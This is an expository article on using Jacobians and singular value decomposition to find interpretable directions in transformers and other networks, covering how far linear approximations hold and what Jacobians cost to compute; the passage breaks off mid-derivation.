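# Using Jacobians to find interpretable directions in large neural networks

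## What a Jacobian is and what it says about a network

A Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of a function that takes several numbers and returns several numbers. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Near a chosen point, the Jacobian gives a linear approximation of the function. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, use this approximation because a large language model has too many nonlinear steps for anyone to trace by hand how a change at an early step affects the words that come out. The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes as a table of numbers, and standard methods from linear algebra can find the most important directions in that table. Calculus alone can't show whether those directions correspond to anything a person would recognise.

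### A network as a function between vectors

After training, a network's weights are fixed, and the network is a function from vectors to vectors. An image classifier, for example, takes a vector of pixel brightness values and returns a vector with one score per class. The network is a chain of smaller functions called layers, and the part of the chain between any two points is also a function from vectors to vectors. An activation is the vector at one of these points when the network processes a particular input.

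Most of the relevant networks are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

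Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions, where h is the residual stream on arrival:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention carries information between token positions. For every position, each of its several heads computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of linear projections of the activations at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. Before attention and again before the MLP, the model normalises the vector, which roughly means dividing it by its size. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, a fixed matrix with one row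 for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score per token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token.

Nearly everything in this list is a matrix multiplication or an addition. The exceptions are the attention weights (which depend on the activations), the nonlinear function in the MLP, the division in the normalisation, and the final softmax. Without them, the model would be one fixed matrix plus a constant, and its Jacobian would be the same for every text.

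### The Jacobian and the linear approximation

Take a function f with n inputs and m outputs. Its Jacobian J at a point x is the m × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j, at x. For a small displacement d,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d.

Linearisation approximates f(x + d) by f(x) + J d, where J is the Jacobian of f at x. The approximation is exact when d is zero, and its error depends on the size of d and how sharply f curves. In this literature, a direction is a vector in the space of inputs or activations along which one can measure an activation or move it. J d is the rate at which the output changes as one starts to move from x along d.

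A function of two variables is enough to show all of this:

f(x, y) = (3 sin x, 4x + 5y + xy).

The derivatives with respect to x and y are 3 cos x and 0 for the first output, and 4 + y and 5 + x for the second. At the origin, J therefore has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). For a step of (0.1, 0.1), the linear prediction is (0.3, 0.9) and the true change is (0.2995, 0.91). The prediction is noticeably worse for a step ten times as long, where it is (3, 9) and the true change is about (2.52, 10). J also depends on the point where it is evaluated. At (π/2, 0) its upper left entry is zero, so a small change in x has no first-order effect on the first output, even though that output depends only on x.

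When one function follows another, their Jacobians multiply. If g acts on the output of f, the Jacobian of the combination is J_g J_f, with J_g taken at f(x), the activation that actually arises. The Jacobian across many layers is therefore a product of one matrix per layer, with the later layers on the left. In a transformer each factor has the form I + A. The identity matrix I is there because the layer adds its output to the stream, and A is the derivative of what the layer adds. Two layers multiply out to

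(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁,

so a small displacement reaches the far end along four routes: straight down the stream, through either layer alone, or through both in turn.

Researchers choose the two ends of the chain to suit their purpose. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) goes from the input embeddings, the vectors with which the tokens enter, to the output, in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) includes measurements from layer to layer: for four open models, it takes the Jacobian from the middle block to the last block, one token ahead, on 96 prompts that range from Swahili Wikipedia to Python code. A further option is to go from a layer to the logits. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the Jacobian from an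 intermediate layer to the final one and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives the first-order effect on every token's score. (Their method, the Jacobian lens, averages such Jacobians over many texts.)

In a transformer, a Jacobian depends on the choice of token positions as well as layers. A displacement at position t can affect the final layer at t and at every later position, and each such pair of positions has its own Jacobian. It can't affect earlier positions, because each position in these models attends only to itself and the positions before it. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a residual stream with 2,304 entries, so the Jacobian for a single pair of positions contains about 5.3 million numbers. All of these Jacobians describe the effects of changing activations or inputs, unlike Jacobians with respect to the weights, which describe the effects of changing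 the network itself.

### Singular vectors and singular values

Nobody can read a matrix of that size entry by entry. The usual way in is the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction vᵢ (a right singular vector), an output direction uᵢ (a left singular vector) and a factor σᵢ ≥ 0 (a singular value), with

J vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ.

The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention σ₁ is the largest factor.

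The unit vector that moves the output most is v₁. Any unit vector d is a combination of the right singular vectors vᵢ, with coefficients cᵢ whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying by J scales the part along each vᵢ by σᵢ, and the resulting output directions are perpendicular, so the squared length of J d is the sum of cᵢ²σᵢ². This sum is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it can't exceed the largest, σ₁², and it equals σ₁² when d = v₁.

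In the two-variable example, JᵀJ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 6.71 and 2.24. The right singular vectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so for a step of fixed length, the output moves most when x and y rise by equal amounts and least when one rises as much as the other falls. A step along either axis alone moves the output by 5 per unit, which is between the two singular values. J turns a circle of small displacements into an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes divided by the circle's radius.

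In real networks, the singular values can be far more unequal than this. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the final layer over 1,000 prompts and found that its singular values fall off rapidly, so a few of the 2,304 directions account for most of the effect. This is a large part of the appeal of using Jacobians, because a person could perhaps examine those few directions.

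### Three questions about a direction

That hope treats three different directions as the same: the one that moves the output most, the one that moves it towards a chosen output such as a particular word, and the one that means something to a person. The singular value decomposition finds only the first, and the result depends on how we choose to measure size.

Finding the direction that most raises a chosen output requires a different calculation. If u is the row of the unembedding matrix for a token such as "dog", and the final normalisation is treated as constant, a displacement d changes that token's score in proportion to uᵀJ d. For a given length of d, the score rises most when d points along Jᵀu. In the two-variable example, if the first output is the chosen score, this direction is the first row of J, which lies along the x axis, 45 degrees from the top singular vector. A chosen score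 also determines the sign of the direction, whereas the decomposition does not, because v₁ and −v₁ move the output equally far.

"Towards a chosen output" can mean the direction that raises that output fastest, or the direction that raises it while leaving the others unchanged. A unit step along the x axis raises the first output by 3, but it also raises the second by 4. Changing the first output while keeping the second fixed requires moving along (5, −4), which raises the first output by only 2.34 per unit. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the two directions can be very different, since the direction that best promotes "dog" will probably promote "puppy" and "cat" too.

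#### How the choice of norm changes the answer

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a vector. So far we have used the ordinary (Euclidean) length for both the input and the output. Suppose instead that the sizes of the changes in x and y can add up to at most 1, and that we measure the output by adding the sizes of its two changes. Then the best move is along the x axis, which gives 7, compared with 5 along the y axis. If we count only the larger of the two output changes, the best move is along the y axis, which gives 5, compared with 4 along the x axis. The same matrix therefore has three different "most sensitive" directions, depending on which norms we use.

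Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for faint patterns that would make image classifiers fail. The natural way to keep a pattern faint is to limit the change to each pixel rather than the length of the whole vector of changes, so they computed what they call (p, q)-singular vectors, which maximise the q-norm of J d while holding the p-norm of d fixed. Ordinary singular vectors are the case p = q = 2.

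The choice of norm is less obvious inside a transformer. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that one can apply any invertible change of coordinates to a layer's activations and undo it in the layers that follow. The network still computes the same function, but the lengths of activations and the angles between them can change. In the two-variable example, measuring x in units a tenth as large moves the top singular vector from the diagonal almost onto the y axis. Stretching the coordinates causes this problem, whereas a pure rotation does not, because it preserves lengths and the singular vectors rotate with everything else. The predicted change in a score for a given displacement, uᵀJ d, is the same in all coordinates. But which displacement is the best of its length depends on the coordinates, both for the direction that promotes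 a chosen word and for the top singular vector. One can defend Euclidean length because the model's own normalisation steps divide by something close to it, but that is more an argument from convenience than a proof.

The output side has a more principled candidate. A displacement that raises every logit by the same amount makes a large change to the vector of logits and no change at all to the probabilities, since softmax responds only to differences between scores. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) accordingly measures output change by the Fisher information, a standard gauge of how far a probability distribution has shifted. At the final activation this gives the matrix

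H = W_Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W_U,

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and p the vector of next-token probabilities. For a displacement d at an earlier layer, the squared size of the shift is then approximately dᵀG d, with G = JᵀHJ. The most sensitive direction is the top eigenvector of G, and one recovers the ordinary singular vectors by putting the identity in place of H. *FishBack* (2026) uses the same construction for steering, which means adding a chosen direction to an activation while the model runs. It makes the point that earlier work had derived its steering directions at the output, where J is the identity, although people usually steer several layers upstream.

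#### Sensitivity and meaning

Choosing a different norm does not make a singular vector meaningful. Suppose x in the example is the temperature of an oven and y is the baking time. Each axis then has a familiar name, but the top singular vector, "hotter and longer by equal amounts", is a mixture with no common name. J would contain the same four numbers if x and y stood for two other quantities, so those numbers alone cannot show what a direction means.

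In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how that concept shows up in the model's behaviour. A Jacobian gives information only about the causal effect, to first order and at one input. Testing whether the activation predicts the concept takes many inputs, some with the concept and some without, and a person to recognise what the first group has in common. They also allow for concepts that a network uses but that have no natural human description, so people might be unable to interpret a direction that meets both conditions.

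The patterns that Khrulkov and Oseledets found show how far the two can come apart. They used 64 images to find directions in pixel space that most disturb a hidden layer, and limited the change in each pixel to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is close to invisible. The best pattern for VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, changed the predicted label on 60 per cent of 50,000 test images. The patterns do not depict dogs or teapots. They are edge-like textures, and the researchers noticed a resemblance to the images that excite edge-detecting units in early layers, so a person can say something about them, if not very much. Nor did a large effect on the hidden layer reliably mean a large effect on the label. In VGG-16, a sister network, a layer with a singular value of 6,283 yielded a pattern that fooled the network half the time, and a layer with a singular value of 1,166 did slightly better,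 at 52 per cent. (Layers differ in scale, so the comparison is a loose one.)

In at least one language model, though, high sensitivity and easily accessible information do seem to go together to a degree. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues split the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B into 1,536 "live" directions with large singular values and 768 "quiet" ones, and discarded the quiet ones. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise things such as a news story's topic from a handful of the activation's coordinates. On a benchmark of 36 tasks, the classifiers did better without the quiet directions at both layers tested and for every split the researchers tried. On a broader set of 113 tasks, the result was about even at one layer and slightly better at the other.

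The low-sensitivity directions still had some effect on the model's predictions. Deleting an activation entirely raises the model's prediction error, and keeping only the high-sensitivity directions avoided 92 to 95 per cent of that increase. The researchers caution that a direction with little effect on average may matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers. They also kept at least 768 directions at a time, so the experiment gives no reason to think that any single singular vector represents an interpretable concept. It does support using sensitivity to narrow a search.

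### Two early uses

Both of the older lines of work behind this literature started from a Taylor expansion, whose first two terms are the linear approximation above. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They computed the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel, which is a single row of the input-to-output Jacobian and takes one backward pass. The absolute values, laid out as an image, form a saliency map, which is bright where a small change in a pixel would alter the score most. Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010 for Bayesian classifiers.

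The maps tended to be brightest where the object was. Simonyan and colleagues entered them in an object-location contest and got an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. This was a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without object positions. They also ran into the ambiguity about chosen outputs when they generated synthetic images to typify a class. They maximised the raw class score rather than the class probability, because the probability can also go up when the scores of other classes go down. Maximising the probability produced less clear images.

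Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each time step. They looked for fixed points, where the state stays the same, and slow points, where it barely changes. Near these points, the linear term of the expansion can outweigh the constant and curvature terms, so the Jacobian describes the motion well. Because the input and output are the same state at successive moments, Sussillo and Barak examined eigenvectors, which are directions that grow or shrink over time without turning. Later work on transformers mostly uses singular vectors instead.

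One of Sussillo and Barak's networks, with 1,000 units, had to store the sign of the last pulse on each of three input lines, giving eight possible memories. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and corresponded to the memories. Most of the others were saddles, stable in every direction but one, and the network passed close to a saddle when it switched from one memory to another. Sussillo and Barak confirmed this by gradually weakening the input pulse and observing that the network's path moved closer to the saddle. They needed both the Jacobian and this experiment to establish that the unstable direction meant "switch this bit".

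Another network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at any of 51 frequencies. For each frequency, the network's state circled a fixed point with two unstable dimensions. The frequency calculated from the Jacobian at that point agreed closely with the target, even though the state's path was far from the point. A transformer processing a text has no such fixed points, so researchers have to linearise it at the activations the text produces, whether or not the function is close to linear there.

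## How far a linear approximation holds in theory

Taylor's theorem limits the error of a linear approximation. Suppose a function f has continuous second derivatives along the straight line from x to x + d. Then

f(x + d) = f(x) + J d + R, where ‖R‖ ≤ ½ M ‖d‖².

The remainder R is the part of the change that the linear approximation misses. M is the largest size of the second derivative of f in the direction of d anywhere on the line, so it measures how fast the Jacobian changes there. If M stays about the same, doubling the step quadruples the bound on R.

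For the earlier two-variable function, f(x, y) = (3 sin x, 4x + 5y + xy), a step of length 0.1 from the origin along (1, 1) raises x and y by about 0.071 each. The linear prediction is off by about 0.005, nearly all of it from the product xy. For a step of length 1, the error is about 0.53, so making the step ten times as long makes the error roughly a hundred times as large. The error also grows from 0.7 to 8 per cent of the predicted change. The bound for the longer step is 0.70, somewhat above the actual error. Along the y axis the error is zero at any length, because f is linear in y when x is zero.

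### From a theorem to a usable radius

If f is smooth and J d isn't zero, there is always some radius within which the error stays below, for example, 10 per cent of the predicted change, but smoothness alone doesn't determine how large that radius is. *FishBack* derives a radius for its local model, which approximates the shift in next-token probabilities by a quadratic form. Let m be the smallest value of that form on unit vectors in the directions under study, and let C‖d‖³ bound the approximation's error within some reference radius. Inside that reference radius, the error is at most a fraction η of the quadratic term for displacements of length up to ηm/(2C). Computing this limit requires a value of C that holds over a whole ball of activations, and finding a tight one for a large model looks about as hard as the original problem.

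The steps that matter in interpretability usually have a set length. For example, to replace one concept with another, we have to move the activation the whole distance between the two. *GAUGE* (2026) proves that, for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, the error in the first-order estimate of such a replacement grows with the square of that distance. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) assumes smoothness and derives similar error terms for replacing a residual-stream vector in a language model. Neither paper establishes that a typical replacement is short enough for the first-order estimate to be accurate.

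The normalisation steps give a rough idea of how short an added vector must be for the linear approximation to hold. RMSNorm, common in recent language models, divides an activation by its length and rescales the result, so for this operation the added vector's length should be measured relative to the activation's. Suppose we add a perpendicular vector one tenth as long as the activation. In units where the normalised activation has length 1, the linear prediction for the added part is 0.1 and the true value is 0.0995. If the added vector is as long as the activation, the prediction is 1 and the true value is 0.71.

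Some published error bounds are weaker than they look. *TensorLens* (2026) collects a transformer's whole computation at an input X into one linear map T, and bounds the error of using T at a nearby input X + ε by

‖T‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖,

where F is the transformer. The second term is the true change in the output. Someone who predicted no change at all would have an error of exactly that size, so the bound can't show that the linear map is better than no prediction. To show that, one needs an error that shrinks faster than the step, as in Taylor's theorem.

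### Kinks and jumps

Some networks lack second derivatives at some points. A ReLU unit returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so networks built only from ReLUs and linear layers are piecewise linear. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) describes how such a network divides its input space into regions with flat sides and applies one affine map (a matrix plus a constant) in each. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) interpret the map as a set of templates, one per class, which the network compares with the input and which change from region to region.

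Inside a linear region, the Jacobian is constant and the linear approximation is exact. The second derivative is zero there, so it doesn't show how close the boundary is. For example, if a single ReLU unit has an input of 0.1, lowering the input by 0.05 lowers the output by 0.05, as predicted. Lowering the input by 2 lowers the output by only 0.1, although the approximation predicts a fall of 2.

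There can be a great many regions. For a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, each at least n₀, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum number is at least

(∏ᵢ₌₁^{L−1} ⌊nᵢ/n₀⌋^{n₀}) · Σⱼ₌₀^{n₀} C(n_L, j),

where C(n_L, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from the last layer. With two inputs and three layers of eight units, this comes to 9,472. A single layer with the same 24 units can make at most 301. These are figures for the best possible choice of weights, which training need not find. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Hanin and Rolnick instead bounded the average number over a range of weights. For someone using a Jacobian, the more useful quantity would be the distance from a given activation to the nearest boundary, and a count of regions doesn't provide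 it.

Averaged over many ReLU units, the error of the linear prediction again grows with the square of the step, as it would with ordinary curvature, although the second derivative is zero at almost every point. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) studies steps in a network's weights, but one of its lemmas applies to any change δ in a unit's input. It gives the average error as about ½ δ² p(0), where p(0) is the density of inputs at zero. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, p(0) is 0.5, so a step of 0.1 takes 5 per cent of the units across the kink at zero, and the average error is 0.0025.

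Current language models mostly use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, and their attention and normalisation would keep them from being piecewise linear even with ReLU. Taylor's theorem applies to smooth models, but a smooth function can bend almost as sharply as one with a kink. For example, softplus, τ log(1 + e^{z/τ}), rounds off the corner of a ReLU over a width of about τ. Its second derivative peaks at 1/(4τ), which is 25 when τ is 0.01.

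Mixture-of-experts models pose a more serious problem because their output can jump. A router scores many small networks, called experts, for each token, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the layer is smooth as long as the selection stays the same and jumps when the experts ranked k and k + 1 swap places. When their scores tie, the new expert gets the old one's weight, so the output jumps by that weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs. Ordinary differentiation treats the selection as fixed, so the Jacobian does not capture the jump.

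The ties occupy zero volume, so an activation almost never sits exactly on one, but a random walk eventually reaches one with probability 1. Tran Huu and colleagues also give a minimum probability of having crossed a tie by a given time. When the typical spread of the noise equals the distance to the nearest tie, this probability is at least 32 per cent. Changing a concept isn't a random walk, but the calculation shows that steps of finite length can easily cross a tie even though ties occupy zero volume.

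### Saturation

Even a perfectly smooth function can have a Jacobian that badly misjudges the effect of a large step. Consider an attention head that chooses between two tokens. The weight on the first is a logistic function of the difference s between their scores:

w(s) = 1 / (1 + e^{−s}), with derivative w(1 − w).

At s = 6 the weight is 0.9975 and the derivative is about 0.0025. Suppose an intervention makes the scores equal, so that s falls to 0. The linear prediction is a change of −6 × 0.0025, or about −0.015. The true change is about −0.498, more than 30 times as large. The head is saturated at s = 6, meaning its weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the scores hardly change it.

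Adding a second-order term improves the prediction only slightly, to −0.059, because the curvature at s = 6 is also small. If M is the largest curvature along the whole path, Taylor's bound on the error is 1.73, which is more than any weight can change. We therefore can't detect this error from derivatives at the starting point, and the worst-case bound is too loose to be useful.

For a move in the opposite direction, from s = 0 to s = 6, the prediction is too large. The slope at s = 0 is 0.25, so the predicted change is +1.5, which would make the weight 2. The same nonlinearity can therefore make the Jacobian understate or overstate a direction's importance, depending on where we compute it.

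*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves that, for any number of tokens, the absolute changes in the attention weights sum to at most half the range of the changes in the scores (the largest change minus the smallest). For two tokens whose scores differ by s, changing s by 0.1 gives a limit of 0.05. The true total is 0.04996 when the scores start out equal, but only about 0.0005 at s = 6. The bound is loose at s = 6 because it must also hold when the scores are equal, where the weights are most sensitive.

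The model's final softmax can saturate too. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses the effect of increasing the strength of a steering vector in a simplified next-token model. At large strengths, the probability can concentrate on a few tokens, or the output can become nearly independent of the prompt. The paper recommends searching for a useful strength below the point where this happens. A first-order calculation doesn't reveal that point, because it predicts that doubling the vector always doubles its effect.

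### What is proved about attention

Much of the theory of smoothness in transformers concerns Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. If the function is differentiable and distances are Euclidean, K is the largest singular value that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in the domain.

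*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The argument is easy to follow when each token is a single number. Suppose the score between tokens i and j is xᵢxⱼ. When xᵢ = 0, all scores for token i are zero, so it attends equally to every token and its output is their mean. As xᵢ moves away from zero, attention shifts towards one end of the tokens' range, and it shifts faster when the tokens are more spread out. With N tokens, the derivative of output i with respect to xᵢ at xᵢ = 0 is 1/N plus the variance of the tokens, and the variance has no upper limit.

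With three tokens at 0, r and −r, the derivative for the first token is (1 + 2r²)/3, which is 1 when r = 1 and 67 when r = 10. The slope at r = 10 is steep only over a short distance. Moving the first token to 0.1 gives an output of 5.8, against a prediction of 6.7, and moving it to 1 gives almost exactly 10, against a prediction of 67. A very large singular value can therefore be a sign that the function is about to saturate, which is a reason for some caution about the directions a Jacobian ranks first.

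Transformers avoid the unbounded case because they normalise activations around attention. Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out the constant's dependence on length. For n tokens of length at most R, and a head in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the constant is at most

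√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)^{1/2}.

Here A is the matrix that produces the scores and V is the matrix that acts on the attended tokens. The bound grows like √n, and the researchers proved that growth at this rate does occur over the relevant range of lengths when attention isn't restricted to earlier positions. They also estimate that a quantity no larger than ‖A‖R² is between 100 and 1,000 in trained models. Even if ‖A‖R² is only 100, the bound for a text of 100 tokens is more than 1,700 times ‖V‖.

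The largest singular value of an attention layer's Jacobian seems to grow more slowly with text length on ordinary text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues computed it on extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, with lengths n from 2 to 100 tokens. In BERT, an older language model, and in an untrained GPT-2, it grew roughly like n^{1/4}, while inputs designed to be difficult produced √n growth. In trained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because activations were larger in longer texts. The theorems cover one head at a time, and for several heads the researchers add up the bounds. The experiments are also weak evidence about models that read whole books, because they stop at 100 tokens.

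A more recent, local version of the bound depends on the head's attention weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the singular values of the softmax Jacobian, diag(a) − aaᵀ, where a is the vector of attention weights. For two tokens with weights w and 1 − w, the only nonzero singular value is 2w(1 − w). This is 0.5 when attention is evenly split and about 0.005 in the saturated example, where the linear prediction was wrong by a factor of more than 30. A low local constant is therefore not evidence that a linear approximation will hold for a large step.

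A Lipschitz constant limits the first derivative, but the error of a linear approximation depends on the second. If the constant is K, the true change and the linear prediction are each at most K‖d‖, so they could differ by as much as 2K‖d‖. As with *TensorLens*, this error bound is of the same order as the effect itself. The bound gets looser with depth because the standard bound on the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is the product of the layers' constants. For 32 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product exceeds four billion. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still lists constraining the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open problem.

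#### Bounds around a particular input

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to what interpretability needs by testing whether a head's most-attended token stays the same when every coordinate of every token's embedding can vary by up to ε. They linearise the stack of layers at the original input and add a term meant to cover the approximation error. In GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and ε = 0.001, they could certify that the most-attended token stayed the same in 70.2 per cent of cases for the first layer. An adversarial search found changes in 27.3 per cent of cases, so no method could have certified more than 72.7 per cent. For the second layer, they certified 47.9 per cent of cases, and the upper limit was 78.1 per cent.

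These perturbations are small. By the researchers' calibration, an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest single-token swap, so replacing a word is well outside the certified region. Past the first layer, they also estimate the remainder from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, so the guarantee there depends on the samples being representative. They found no counterexample in 450 tests.

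Testing even this small region revealed a difference between two heads in GPT-2's first layer that would not have shown up on a single input. Earlier work had put both in the same category, heads that attend to a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, one head kept its most-attended token in all 60 test sentences, but the researchers could certify this for the other head in only one.

### Agreement between Jacobians at different inputs

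Besides being a poor guide to a large step, the Jacobian at one input may not resemble the Jacobians at other inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that it often doesn't in deep ReLU networks without skip connections (additions like those in the residual stream). They fed 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2 into untrained networks with one input and one output, and plotted the derivative at each. The derivative changed gradually in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, so its value at one point was almost useless for predicting its value at the next.

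The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU on it is active. Suppose each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Then half of the units active for the first input are also active for the second, so the fraction of active paths that the two inputs share halves with each layer. After L layers, the correlation between the two derivatives is 1/2^L, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 24 layers.

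Skip connections slow the loss of correlation. Each layer contributes the identity, which is the same for both inputs, plus a part that is half shared. The correlation per layer is (1 + ½)/(1 + 1) = ¾, which leaves 0.001 after 24 layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using statistics from a batch of inputs, helps much more. With it and a factor β on each layer's contribution, the correlation falls only like 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of about 0.1 when β = 1 and 0.7 when β = 0.1.

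It is unclear how much of this carries over to a modern transformer. The theorems cover fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, and the researchers expect shattering to decrease during training. A working language model has trained weights, attention, usually smooth activations, and a normalisation that acts on each token's vector separately. The halving argument also concerns two unrelated inputs, whereas two versions of a sentence that differ in one word presumably share more active paths. The part that seems most likely to carry over is the role of the identity matrix, which is the same for all inputs.

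There is evidence that Jacobians at different activations agree much better in trained models. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, report strong correlations between a single layer's Jacobians at different activations that the model can reach. The shared identity matrix may account for part of this. Their result also covers only one layer at a time, and small differences can compound when one multiplies the Jacobians of 30 or more layers. The result is compatible with shattering over the full depth, but it makes the most pessimistic reading of the 2017 theorems hard to defend for trained transformers.

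### Random steps and chosen steps

High dimension can make a linear approximation look worse or better than it is. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, so each output has about 2.7 million distinct second derivatives. An error bound has to allow for the worst combination of them, so it can greatly overstate the error. But a step can also be larger than it looks, because changing every entry by only 0.01 gives a step of length 0.48.

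A random step, by contrast, mostly goes in directions that have little effect. Suppose an output depends only on movement along a single direction v. A random unit vector in 2,304 dimensions has a component of about 1/48 along v. It produces about 1/48 of the first-order effect but only about 1/2,304 of the second-order effect, which scales with the square of the component. The linear approximation's error, relative to the change it predicts, is therefore about 48 times smaller than for a step of the same length along v.

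Boundaries between experts behave similarly. Suppose a boundary passes through the centre of a ball of radius R. By the volume formula of Tran Huu and colleagues, about 1.3 per cent of the ball lies within 0.01R of the boundary in two dimensions, and about 38 per cent in 2,304 dimensions. A step of length 0.01R straight towards the boundary crosses it from any of those points, but in 2,304 dimensions a random step of the same length crosses it from only about 0.3 per cent of the points in the ball.

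Tests with random noise can make a model seem more linear than it is along the directions that interest researchers. The model responds strongly to a direction that changes one concept into another, and the function may well curve more along that direction than it does under noise of the same length.

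## Computing Jacobians in models with billions of parameters

Software computes Jacobians with automatic differentiation, the same technique that computes gradients during training. The software has a derivative rule for each elementary operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax, and uses the chain rule to combine their derivatives.

Automatic differentiation can work through the network in either direction. Suppose the part of the network under study has three layers with Jacobians A₁, A₂ and A₃, so its full Jacobian is J = A₃A₂A₁. In forward mode, the software starts with a displacement v at the early end and computes A₁v, then A₂(A₁v), then A₃(A₂(A₁v)), which equals Jv. This is a Jacobian-vector product. In reverse mode, the software first runs the model and stores the activations, then carries a vector u back from the late end. It computes uᵀA₃, then (uᵀA₃)A₂,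 and finally uᵀJ, which is a vector-Jacobian product. Neither mode builds J or even the three layer Jacobians, because each step needs only the layer's weights and activations.

The earlier two-variable function has a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) at the origin. A forward-mode pass with v = (1, 0) gives (3, 4), the first column. A backward pass with u = (1, 0) gives (3, 0), the first row. Computing the whole matrix therefore takes one forward-mode pass per input or one backward pass per output.

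### The size of the matrix and the cost of a pass

The size of an activation Jacobian depends on the model's width (the number of entries in the residual stream) and on how many token positions we include. The number of parameters affects how much computation each pass takes. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass to the activations takes about the same. The backward pass in training takes twice as many because it also computes gradients for the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, these counts exclude the parameters of experts that don't run. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis on the forum LessWrong, measured the forward pass and the backward pass to the activations on GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. The backward pass took 0.95 times as many operations as the forward pass, but 1.3 times as long.

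A model with width 8,192 and 80 layers would have roughly 64 billion parameters. For one pair of positions, the Jacobian from one layer to the final layer has 8,192², or about 67 million, entries and occupies 134 MB at 16 bits per entry. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the Jacobian between all positions at one layer and all positions at the final layer has about 6.7 × 10¹³ entries and occupies 134 TB. Almost half the entries are zero because a position can't affect earlier ones, but computing the rest would still take about 8.2 million backward passes.

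### Why averaging is cheaper

The Jacobian lens, which uses an averaged Jacobian to translate activations into words, doesn't need a separate matrix for every pair of positions. Write z_{t′} for the final activation at position t′ and h_{ℓ,t} for the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Choose one coordinate i of the final activation and add it up over all positions:

Gᵢ = Σ_{t′} z_{t′,i}.

One backward pass from this number gives

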